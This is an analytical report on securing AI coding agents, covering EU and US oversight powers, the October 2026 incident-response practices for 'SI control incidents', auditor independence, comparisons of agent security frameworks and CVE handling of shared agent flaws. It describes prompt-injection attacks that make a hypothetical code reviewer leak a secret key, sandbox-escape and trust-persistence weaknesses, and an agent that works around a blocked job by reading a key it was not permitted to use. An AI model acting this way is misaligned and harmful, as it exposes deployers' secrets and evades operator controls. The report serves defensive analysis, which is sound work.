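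The European Commission has much stronger powers over models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require access to them, including their source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU also regulates more models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs adversarial testing, if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The AI Act also lets the Commission's AI Office supervise an AI system built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both, which could cover A's model and harness together. But the Office would enforce only the duties the Act sets for that kind of system, and it sets few for an ordinary code reviewer.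 The Office also wouldn't have this power if D had combined A's model with another company's harness.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers.

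The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to public disclosure:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff and procedures ready.
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors.
- **Respond:** preserve evidence, and contain or shut down the activity.
- **Recover:** check that containment works before restarting the agents.
- **Report:** work with affected parties, notify the government, and inform the public.

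According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices recommend that outside auditors and evaluators assess an organisation's protocols for controlling agents, monitoring them and detecting incidents. Senior managers would still decide whether the remaining risk was low enough to start or resume work, so an auditor who found serious faults would have no power to keep an agent switched off.

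The agencies built much of the guidance around the "SI control incident", in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls. A footnote excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model, because the agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions.

Suppose the code reviewer can't finish a job, looks for a workaround, reads a key it wasn't supposed to use, and posts it in a comment. That could be a control incident. If it posts the same key because of instructions in a stranger's pull request, the footnote excludes the event, even though D suffers the same loss and has to replace the key.

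An organisation that follows the definition closely might therefore leave prompt injection out of its severity scores, drills and count of near misses, and out of the voluntary reports that the agencies invite companies to send to CAISSI and the NSA. An outside auditor hired to assess how well the organisation detects control incidents could do the job properly without planting any instructions in a ticket.

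The agencies drew the line there because the agent is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or its information is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Older guidance and reporting duties already cover attacks by outsiders, and a prompt injection that steals a key is still a cybersecurity incident. To fill some of the gap, NIST is considering one update to its general guidance for attacks on AI systems and possibly another for misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

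Investigators often can't tell the two apart at first. If D finds its key in a public comment, it has to reconstruct what the agent read before it can say who, if anyone, gave the instruction. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, warned that ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection. They also found AI incidents hard to reproduce, because a model can respond differently under similar conditions. When the evidence is unclear, a company that wants fewer control incidents on its record has some reason to blame planted text.

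The agencies tell organisations to monitor the model, the harness, the host machine and the network. Parnes, the security executive, notes that this list leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. For D, the record of how the reviewer's token was used on B's platform may be the best evidence available, since the agent didn't write it. Parnes's point is sound, though he has an interest in wider monitoring because his company sells incident response.

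Much of the guidance would help against prompt injection anyway. Narrow permissions, a short list of permitted network addresses and a quick way to stop the agent all limit the damage, whoever caused it. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. That would make the exclusion of prompt injection more important, because a deployer could show in court that it followed all ten practices even if it had never tested its agent against planted text.

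### Access, skill and independence

An outside auditor has much the same access as whoever hires it. A can't show the auditor how D has configured the reviewer, D can't show it the inside of A's model, and C can refuse to take part in either case. The right of access in Illinois solves this only for materials that a large developer holds and that an audit of catastrophic risk needs.

Contracts could secure some of the cooperation an audit needs from vendors. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger provisions on vendors' responsibilities and on notifying customers about incidents. D could ask A, B and C to admit the same auditor, though only a large customer would have much chance of persuading all three. A public authority with powers over agent products could help smaller customers, as could a certifier that made suppliers' cooperation a condition of certification.

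The right combination of skills is also scarce. An auditor of the code reviewer has to know how to attack a model, how B's platform passes credentials between parts of a job, and how to collect evidence that will withstand a challenge. AIUC-1 divides this work between accounting firms, which know about evidence, and the startup AIUC, which knows about attacks. This is practical, but it leaves the most technical judgements to the party with the most interests in the result.

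An outside evaluator can also cause harm. Parnes writes that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner put the company's agents on the live internet during tests in 2026, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to harness and operational failures. According to Parnes, about half of the incidents that four leading laboratories disclosed between July and October affected an outside party.

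An audit across several vendors would carry more of this risk, because the auditor would send attacks through systems that other people use. A test ticket in C's live bug tracker could reach another customer's agent. The auditor should work on copies where it can, and someone else should confirm that those copies have no route to real systems. The contract should also name the person who can stop the test. The October practices are useful here because the agencies wrote them for evaluators as well as developers.

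Payment is the hardest part of keeping auditors independent. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor every year, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The act already makes large developers pay a share of the state's cost of administering it. The state could also collect the cost of audits this way and assign the auditors itself. A similar levy on agent vendors could pay for tests of small tool servers like C's, whose developers could never afford an audit.

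Publishing audit results needs similar care. Some redaction is reasonable while a flaw remains unfixed, but the Illinois act lets the developer make the redactions, and a cautious or embarrassed company could remove the description of what the auditor tested along with the details of what went wrong. D needs to know whether the auditor tested the version of the agent that D uses, with a tool server attached and secrets on the runner, even if the details of an attack are withheld.

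## Whether one security framework can cover the whole attack surface

Whoever audits the code reviewer needs criteria to test it against. Several organisations publish security frameworks, which list threats, controls or management duties to help companies organise this work. Vendors, deployers and outside auditors could all use one framework and compare their results if it covered every part of an agent and every connection between the parts.

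No published framework covers the whole attack surface of AI agents yet, partly because the existing ones were written for different purposes. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), for instance, classes NIST's main AI framework as broad guidance and MITRE's as a knowledge base of individual attack techniques. Either kind of document can be complete without showing whether a specific entry point to an agent is secured.

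### What each framework is made to do

The best-known list of threats to agents is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025), a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

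An attack on the code reviewer could begin as goal hijacking, when a stranger's pull request redirects the agent, and end as privilege abuse, when the agent uses D's token. The list would help D think of both. OWASP calls it "a clear starting point", which seems about right. OWASP itself has not tried to fit everything into one list. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites three OWASP lists, one each for agents, the skills people add to agents, and applications built on language models.

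MITRE ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and divided attacks into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the ways of reaching them). Version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 16 tactics and 84 techniques.

In February, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified the techniques attackers rely on most. A defender who blocks one of these techniques can presumably stop several attacks at once. By May, MITRE (2026) had also written code that imitates attacks, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and planned to release it publicly.

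ATLAS covers only some of the steps in an attack on the reviewer. It includes techniques for the injection, but a tester would look in ATT&CK for what a thief does with a stolen key. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining the two this way, so describing a single attack can require two catalogues from the same organisation.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover how organisations manage AI. NIST published its voluntary framework in 2023 and divided the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for this work, and a company can seek certification against it. An organisation could use either one to decide who approves new agents and what happens after an incident.

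*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes NIST's AI documents as risk frameworks that intentionally leave infrastructure security to other documents, such as SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Neither AI document is a list of technical safeguards.

Bregkou works for the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), which publishes such a catalogue for AI, the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, from July 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. A control objective is a result that a safeguard should achieve, such as keeping unauthorised people away from a model. The CSA also supplies a questionnaire with 320 questions, and separate guidance for model providers, application providers, "orchestrated service providers", cloud providers and customers.

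In the example, A is both a model provider and an application provider, B is roughly a cloud provider, and D is a customer, but C is harder to place. Of the frameworks described here, the matrix comes closest to dividing the work by owner, and the four companies could use it to agree on who does what. But A could meet its objective for screening text, and B could meet its objective for storing tokens, without anyone checking whether A's file-reading tool could reach a token on B's runner.

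| Framework | Kind | Unit of analysis | What it can't tell an auditor of the code reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | List of threats | A risk | Whether the agent's token allows it to change code |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attacks | An attacker's technique | Whether a known technique works against D's settings |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Guidance on managing risk | An organisation's handling of risk | Whether a stranger's ticket can reach the model |
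| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | An organisation's policies and procedures | Whether C has changed its server since D approved it |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Set of controls | A control objective | Whether A's and B's safeguards work in combination |

### A comparison of 16 frameworks

An organisation could combine several frameworks, but it would want to know how far each one fills the others' gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) contains the most detailed figures on this. The researchers scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work together and may share tools or memory. These frameworks included OWASP's agentic work, ATLAS and the NIST framework, along with documents from Google, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the US Defense Department, but not ISO/IEC 42001 or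 the CSA's matrix.

Each framework received 1 to 3 points for every threat. One point meant minimal guidance, two meant moderate or indirect coverage, and three meant a direct and specific remedy. Nguyen and colleagues counted a threat as covered if the framework scored at least 2.

By that measure, OWASP's agentic work came first, covering 65.3% of the threats. That score is for a suite of five documents, so the Top 10 alone would probably have scored lower. A toolkit from the Defense Department's chief AI office (CDAO) and ATFAA/SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services, tied for second at 62.2%. ATLAS covered 52.8% and the NIST framework 48.7%. Guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit came last at 6.2%.

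None of the 16 covered the following five threats:

- Abuse of an agent's efficiency settings and resource limits
- Data leaks through the stored state of Monte Carlo tree search, a method of planning by trying out many possible sequences of steps
- Unpredictable results from the same planning method
- Unpredictable results from hierarchical planning, which breaks a task into smaller ones
- "Other" ways of exploiting trust between agents

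The last of these is a leftover category, which no framework could be expected to address. The three that involve planning methods are real subjects but wouldn't be high priorities for D.

According to the paper's abstract, no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category, which seems to contradict these results. If OWASP had covered at most half of the threats in every category, it could not have covered 65.3% of the total. The averages for the nine categories, in the last column of the table, also rule the claim out.

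| Category | Threats | Best framework | Its average score | Fewest threats it can have covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 | 11 |
| Data leakage | 34 | CDAO | 1.71 | 12 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, CDAO and ATLAS | 2.14 | 4 |
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 | 11 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 | 9 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | CDAO | 1.68 | 12 |
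| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 | 19 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA (EU) | 1.83 | 5 |
| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 | 9 |

The last column follows from the averages. In identity and provenance, for example, OWASP's average of 2.16 over 19 threats amounts to 41 points. A framework that covers none of these threats gets 19 points, and each covered threat adds at most two more, so OWASP must cover at least 11 of the 19. By the same calculation, the best framework covers most of the threats in six of the nine categories.

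The body of the paper makes a different claim, which the abstract was probably meant to summarise. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged each category's scores over all 16 frameworks, no category reached 1.6, the level they take to mean that most frameworks provide meaningful coverage. Memory poisoning came closest, at 1.578, and non-determinism, where an agent may behave differently under the same conditions, scored lowest, at 1.231. So most frameworks do poorly in most categories, but the best ones cover more than half of several categories.

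Counting a score of 2 as coverage is also generous. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office's AI framework contains no specific technical controls, yet it reached 40.9% because they gave it the middle score for 79 threats. They reasoned that its duties on matters such as traceability and human oversight put some pressure on organisations to deal with those threats. OWASP received the top score for only 28 threats, or 14.5%, and ATLAS for about 19. A company that followed all of OWASP's agentic guidance would have specific remedies for about one in seven of the listed threats.

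### What two frameworks cover together

An organisation might reasonably choose OWASP for its threats and ATLAS for its attack techniques. OWASP covers 126 threats (65.3%) and ATLAS covers 102 (52.8%). Together they cover at least 126, if OWASP includes everything ATLAS covers, and at most 188, if they overlap as little as possible, because no framework covers the remaining five. The combined share could therefore be anywhere from 65% to 97%, and the totals alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

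The averages show that ATLAS adds little on data leakage and non-determinism. ATLAS averaged 1.532 over the 109 threats in the four categories that Nguyen and colleagues assign to an agent's operation, a total of 167 points. It scored 71 of these points in trust exploitation and 15 in injection, which leaves 81 for the 68 threats in the other two categories. Every threat scores at least one point, so ATLAS covers at most 13 of those 68.

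Many of the data-leakage threats concern things like GPU memory or traffic patterns at a load balancer and have little to do with stolen keys. For a deployer worried about leaks, adding ATLAS to OWASP may not close most of the gap.

### How far to trust the comparison

The list of threats is the weakest part of the study. Nguyen and colleagues gave a generative AI model a long technical description of agent systems and prompted it to generate possible attacks. They later organised the roughly 1,700 results into 193 main threats. The only outside check they describe is an initial review by one specialist with an NVIDIA certification. They state in a disclaimer that the threats are plausible but do not necessarily correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities or real attacks.

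The paper is a response to a NIST request for information, written on behalf of Crew Scaler, a small organisation that was applying for charitable status. A second team should repeat the scoring before anybody uses the percentages to choose a framework, though the paper's origin doesn't make the scores wrong.

The percentages also depend on how finely the list divides each subject. Injection accounts for only seven of the 193 threats, or 3.6%, while non-determinism accounts for 34. An attacker who targets the code reviewer would almost certainly start with injection, so D should give those seven threats far more weight than 3.6%. If Nguyen and colleagues had split injection into 34 threats, the frameworks that handle it well would have scored higher with the same text.

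The study also deliberately leaves out much of the ordinary attack surface. Its prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented for single models. This makes sense for a paper on multi-agent systems, but it puts general frameworks at a disadvantage, and the code reviewer is a single agent. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version of ATLAS with 14 tactics, two fewer than the November 2025 version.

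The order of the frameworks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the same list and scale applied to all 16. It makes sense that guidance for agents scored higher than general policies on responsible AI. But OWASP (65.3%) led the second-place framework (62.2%) by only six threats, and a different reviewer could easily reverse their order.

### Disagreements about what counts as coverage

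Cisco has tried to cover the whole attack surface with one framework. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning each cover "only slices" of the problem. Their own framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, with separate lists for MCP and for supply chains. It also has 25 categories of harmful content, such as toxic text, which D would hardly need when testing a code reviewer for leaks.

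Chang and colleagues compare the frameworks on seven points and give their own a "yes" on every one. They give ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, although Nguyen and colleagues later scored it highest of 16 frameworks on threats that exploit trust between agents. Both teams looked at roughly the same catalogue, so they probably meant different things by coverage. Cisco also has a commercial interest in showing that the existing frameworks fall short.

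Ratings of the NIST framework differ even more. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) rates its coverage of threats to MCP as "none" because it doesn't list operational threats. Nguyen and colleagues put its coverage of multi-agent threats at 48.7%. They counted general duties to identify and manage risks as indirect coverage, and their discussion of the framework includes NIST's separate catalogue of attacks. Either rating alone could mislead a reader about how well the framework covers agents.

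Shen and colleagues compiled their own list of 38 threats to systems that use MCP, the standard that connects the code reviewer to C's server. They searched the MCP specification for anything an attacker could control, forge or exhaust, and compared what they found with existing frameworks. They then dropped every threat they couldn't support with evidence from a laboratory or real use. Their list is therefore better grounded than the list of 193 threats, but much narrower.

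Shen and colleagues found that some threats don't fit neatly into OWASP's categories. One is the "rug pull" (MCP-16 in their numbering), in which a tool server changes its behaviour after somebody has approved it. They report that it falls under several OWASP agentic categories but matches none of them precisely. One auditor might reasonably file it as a supply-chain flaw, and another as tool misuse because of what the agent does next.

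This makes coverage hard to count. If two auditors put the same failure under different headings, their reports will appear to describe two problems. If D marks a category as covered after testing one threat in it, the rug pull may go untested under every heading where it could belong. Shen and colleagues sort their threats by the kind of remedy each needs, which is more useful to someone who has to fix them. Cisco's framework has the same problem as OWASP's because it puts each technique under one objective, though Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a technique often serves several.

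The CSA's figures have a related problem. Bregkou compares the matrix with five other documents and counts how many of the matrix's 247 control objectives each document covers fully, partly or not at all.

| Compared with the CSA's matrix | Fully covered | Partly covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 (Germany's criteria for AI cloud services) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
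| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI framework and its generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These numbers measure how much of the CSA's matrix appears in the other documents, but not what those documents contain that the matrix lacks. Many of the gaps are intentional. AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents, omits 104 of the matrix's objectives but leaves 97 of them to established general security standards, including those on buildings and staff.

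Bregkou counts the remaining seven as real additions by the CSA. One of them is a control for prompt injection, even though AIUC attacks agents with prompt injections as part of certification. She may be distinguishing between requiring a defence and testing whether an attack works, but a buyer who read only the count could think that AIUC-1 ignored prompt injection.

### Connections between parts

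Better definitions would make the ratings easier to compare, but they wouldn't solve the problem of composition, because parts that each pass their own tests can still be unsafe together. Shen and colleagues describe an attack from early 2025, similar to the code reviewer example, in which malicious files in public repositories led a coding assistant to use a second tool to send out data from private repositories. They argue that no single entry in any existing framework adequately describes this attack.

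The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of parts. The code reviewer's six parts make 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the two parts have different owners. If D connected a second tool server from another developer, there would be 21 pairs, 19 of them with different owners.

Thirteen is an upper bound because some pairs, such as A's model and C's server, exchange text only through the harness. In the example as described, probably seven of the 13 pairs interact directly. The harness interacts with the platform, the runner, the tool server and D's configuration, and the configuration also affects the platform, the runner and the tool server.

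Testing those seven pairs would be manageable, but it wouldn't be enough. A malicious ticket travels from C's server through the harness to the model, and the model's reply then makes the harness read a secret that D placed on B's runner. Every pair along the way may work as its owners intended, so the auditor has to follow the whole path. The possible paths depend on which tools and permissions D has chosen.

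Lists that treat errors as separate events can miss problems that arise when agents interact. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies several threats that an earlier OWASP guide left out or covered only partly. In one, an agent becomes confused when it works from text by several other agents with different roles. In another, a model's mistake spreads because the next agent trusts it.

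A framework therefore can't list every dangerous combination in advance, but a single framework is still possible. It could include a general rule, such as treating all text from another owner's part as untrusted, and require the auditor to apply it along every path in the system being audited. The 2025 paper proposes its additions as extensions to OWASP's existing guide, so even these researchers didn't think the new threats needed a separate framework.

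### The case for one base catalogue

Many safeguards for agents are much older than agents. Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs, isolation means keeping it away from everything else, and logging means recording what it did. If the code reviewer can't reach any secrets, an injection can't make it leak them, whether an auditor classifies the attack as goal hijacking or as a rug pull. Respondents to NIST's request for information widely agreed that such principles could be adapted to agents.

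*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the five countries' joint guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, also aims to help organisations "align AI risk management with existing cybersecurity frameworks" (quoted in Paone, 2026). TechInformed reports that the agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to start with low-risk tasks. This advice would be sensible for almost any new system.

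NSA (2026) refers to the "unique risks" of agentic AI in its announcement of the guidance. The two statements are compatible, because existing controls can address new risks. A firewall, for instance, can stop a hijacked agent from sending data to an unapproved address.

The simplest version of this approach would be one general catalogue of controls with profiles for different kinds of system. A profile for coding agents, for example, would contain the relevant controls from the catalogue, adapted to those agents, and any controls the catalogue lacks. NIST plans something similar, called overlays. Organisations that already use the general catalogue would have less to learn, and auditors could use the same name for each safeguard.

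The CSA has already built its matrix this way, by extending its existing cloud computing controls to AI. Seventeen of the 18 domains come from the cloud version, and the new one, on model security, has 13 controls. Organisations that already use the cloud matrix can keep most of their existing work. This shows that a general catalogue can include controls for AI, but Bregkou gives no evidence on whether auditors who use the matrix find more flaws.

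A Defense Department guide from July 2025 is less encouraging. It applies an existing government catalogue of controls to AI systems and uses threats from ATLAS to prioritize those controls. Nguyen and colleagues found that it covers infrastructure well, including access control and network boundaries, but has no applicable controls for instructions hidden in web content or for malicious tool descriptions, two obvious ways to attack an agent. They attribute these gaps to a list of threats built around older machine-learning systems. The department could update that list.

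They also point out that the guide assumes an administrator decides in advance who may do what, whereas agents can pass on authority while they talk to each other. This problem is harder to fix with an update. One answer is to stop agents from passing on authority. NIST's tenets for agent identity keep access rules outside the agent's own reasoning, which would restore the assumption behind the old controls. That would make agents less flexible, but an organisation might well accept this for an agent with access to secrets.

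Some attacks would remain, such as the injection that makes the code reviewer praise a dangerous change, so a profile for coding agents would need extra controls. Shen and colleagues' five groups of remedies support this. Three rely largely on familiar measures, including signed software, access policies and resource limits. The other two, which involve screening tool descriptions and separating outside text from instructions, are more specific to language models.

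One base catalogue with good profiles could probably include nearly all the controls that the code reviewer needs. But D would still have to make its own map of the system, because no catalogue lists D's permissions or the paths between its suppliers' products.

### Evidence that would decide the question

The easiest evidence to get would be the individual scores behind Nguyen and colleagues' percentages. With those, anyone could count how many threats ATLAS covers among the 67 that OWASP does not. A second team could then score the same frameworks without seeing the first results. If the two teams disagreed about a third of the threats, small differences in the rankings would mean very little.

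An experiment with auditors would be more convincing. The organisers would build copies of several agent systems and plant faults in them, some within a single component and others spanning components with different owners. One group of auditors would work from a general catalogue with a profile for agents, and another, with the same time and access, from a combination such as OWASP's list, ATLAS and the CSA's matrix. If both groups found about the same share of the faults that span components, there would be little reason to maintain so many frameworks.

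The experiment would have to be fairly large. If one group found 80% of the faults and the other 60%, the organisers would need about 80 planted faults per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming results for each fault were independent. They should also check how often auditors in the same group find the same faults, because a framework that helps only its best users find many faults would make a poor common standard.

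## Whether a weakness shared by several vendors is recorded and fixed

An auditor who finds a fault in vendor A's harness can report it to A. The thousand other companies that run the same harness will hear of it only if somebody publishes it where they look, which for most of them is the list of CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. That list suits a bug in one product much better than a weakness that several vendors have built into their agents independently, and vendors often deny that such a weakness is a vulnerability.

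### How a flaw gets a CVE

MITRE runs the CVE Program and CISA oversees it, but authorised organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that there are more than 530 CNAs. They include software companies, open-source projects, researchers and bug bounty providers. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVEs in 2026 by early August.

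The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a CVE ID. Each CNA has an approved scope, which for a software company is usually its own products, so the vendor is often the first to judge whether its product has a vulnerability.

Suppose A is a CNA and a researcher has already published a flaw in A's harness. A has 72 hours to respond. If it refuses or stays silent, a higher body in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If so, that body must tell another CNA to assign a CVE, again within 72 hours.

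The researcher has less leverage before publication. If the vendor denies that a vulnerability exists, the researcher must use a dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts the vulnerability but won't assign a CVE, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to assign one. CNAs may not assign CVEs to flaws that nobody expects to publish, so a company can pay for a report and fix the flaw without creating a public record.

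Bounty terms could make this worse, because they often restrict what a researcher may publish. The CVE Program partly addresses this problem by requiring each CNA to offer a way to request a CVE without terms that obstruct assignment or publication. A CNA that doesn't offer one loses its right to decide first whether to assign a CVE.

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Every record must name at least one product, and CNAs generally assign separate CVEs to flaws that a developer could fix independently. Recording vulnerabilities by product suits deployer D, which needs to know whether it runs an affected version and which version to install instead.

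In the code-review example, a harness that lets strangers read D's key would probably qualify as a vulnerability, since A can correct it. D's decision to give the agent a token that can change code would not, because CNAs are told not to treat well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the default settings as vulnerabilities.

### One weakness in several products

The programme's rules for flaws found in more than one product depend on whether the products share code or rely on the same specification or function.

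| Situation | CVEs | Example with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Products share the vulnerable code | One | Two harnesses include the same faulty library |
| Products have a similar flaw in separate code | Normally one each | Three vendors each expose secrets to strangers' text |
| Products use a specification that has a secure way of being used | One for each vulnerable product | Several tool servers implement MCP carelessly |
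| Products use a specification that has no secure option | One | MCP itself, if it had a flaw that no implementation could avoid |

Guan's "Comment and Control" attack belongs in the second row. Anthropic, Google and GitHub wrote their agents separately, so the attack could result in one CVE for each agent but none for the pattern the agents share. A company that read the CVE for Anthropic's agent would have no particular reason to check its GitHub agent.

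The last two rows matter for MCP because the people involved may disagree about whether a secure option exists. In one headline listed with the news article *Even Claude agrees*, researchers say that Anthropic won't own a "design flaw" in MCP that puts 200,000 servers at risk. If a CNA isn't sure whether a secure option exists, it should assign a separate CVE to each vulnerable product. This is a sensible default, but it spreads a possible fault in the standard across the records of everyone who used it.

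Prompt injection is an even harder case. If there is no secure way to let a language model read untrusted text, a literal reading of the last row would give the whole problem a single CVE. No update would fix it, and a security tool that checked for it would flag nearly every agent on the market.

CNAs have another reason not to assign that CVE. The CVE programme tells them that getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence isn't normally a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. A filter that stops 98% of injections is imperfect, so a stranger who gets a sentence past it probably hasn't found a flaw that qualifies for a CVE. If the harness then hands over D's key, that may well qualify.

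NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position. This division is mostly right for deployers, because a harness has numbered versions and its developer can usually fix it without retraining a model. But the CVE list then records the consequences of prompt injection separately for each product and has no entry for their common cause.

### The programme's position on AI

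The CVE programme doesn't exempt AI products. A CNA may not use the type of technology as its only reason for granting or refusing a CVE, and AI is one of the examples in the rules. If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign the CVE so that people can discuss the issue under one name. The programme must consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" problem.

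The CVE Board (2025) discussed the strategy of an AI working group in January 2025 and planned a blog post on the group's findings. In October, Maugeri (2025) still considered it unclear in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* whether the CVE programme was ready to capture AI-related flaws properly.

The CVE Program has recently focused more on flaws that AI finds than on flaws in AI agents. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for its forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July 2026, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary CNA status, which lets them assign CVEs to flaws that their models discover in certain software. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) dates Anthropic's designation to 28 July.

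The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms of the pilot, which runs for six months before a formal review. People must validate the findings, and the AI company must provide reproducible evidence. The company may not assign a CVE if the product's maker is a CNA. So if one of Anthropic's models found a flaw in a Google agent, Google would still be the first to decide whether to assign a CVE.

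The pilot could do more for developer C. If C isn't a CNA, the AI company has to contact C and let it choose who assigns the CVE. After 72 hours, the AI company can assign and publish one itself if nobody else has. The CVE Program also recommends testing products whose makers aren't CNAs or don't respond to reports. A model could test C's server fairly cheaply.

### "Vulnerability" or "expected behaviour"

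Many reports never receive a CVE because the vendor says its product is working as intended. In February 2026 researchers described a weakness shared by Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. When a user approves a project folder, the approval carries over to later sessions, even if somebody has changed the folder's settings. A developer who approved a harmless project could later run a stranger's program without seeing another approval prompt.

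According to Antunovic in the security firm Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, all three vendors closed the report without a fix. Anthropic marked it "Informative", OpenAI gave it the lowest priority and Google chose "Won't Fix". Antunovic accepts that the behaviour is by design. But Mindgard points out that Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's settings, so OpenAI would only have to withdraw the approval when the fingerprint changed.

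A related dispute followed Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, which covers Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Adversa reported that a copied project could run code outside the sandbox after a single keypress, or with no keypress on machines that run automated jobs. The blog FixVibeCode says Anthropic declined the report, arguing that a user who agrees to trust a folder consents to all of its settings. This argument has some force when a person has read the trust prompt and pressed a key. But nobody sees a prompt in an automated job, so it is hard to say who consented.

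The vendors' best argument is that a documented limit isn't a defect, since otherwise every powerful tool would need a CVE for its capabilities alone. If A tells its customers to run the reviewer only on pull requests from people they trust, a customer who runs it on everyone's pull requests has chosen the risk. The CVE Program gives this argument some support, because it lets a CNA decide that a default setting isn't a vulnerability if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known.

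But both conditions have to hold, and a sentence in A's manual doesn't make a default widely known. CNAs should count a default as a vulnerability if it behaves in surprising ways or if an attacker can exploit it directly.

Vendors can also argue that an identifier without a patch helps nobody. Security teams already have more CVEs than they can handle. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability response at CISA, told a conference that not all vulnerabilities matter. Katie Noble, a member of the CVE programme's board, doubted that the programme could keep up with the number of vulnerabilities coming in (Cybersecurity Dive quotes both). A thousand new entries for design limits would make it harder to notice the flaws that someone can fix today.

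The programme nevertheless tells CNAs to assign CVEs whether or not a fix exists. This is right for agents, because deployers can reduce their own risk without a patch once they are told of a problem.

Researchers worry most about flaws that a vendor has fixed quietly. In *Even Claude agrees*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company fixed a hole in Claude Code's sandbox in version 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026. When Guan reported the hole on 3 April, Anthropic closed his report as a duplicate of its own finding. The spokesperson said anyone can view the fix in the public code. Guan didn't dispute the dates, but said they were not the core issue.

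A company still on an older version would have had to read Anthropic's code changes to learn that it was exposed, which few companies do. The Next Web argues that AI vendors shouldn't be excused from disclosure, because a stolen GitHub token does the same damage whether the thief used prompt injection or a traditional memory bug.

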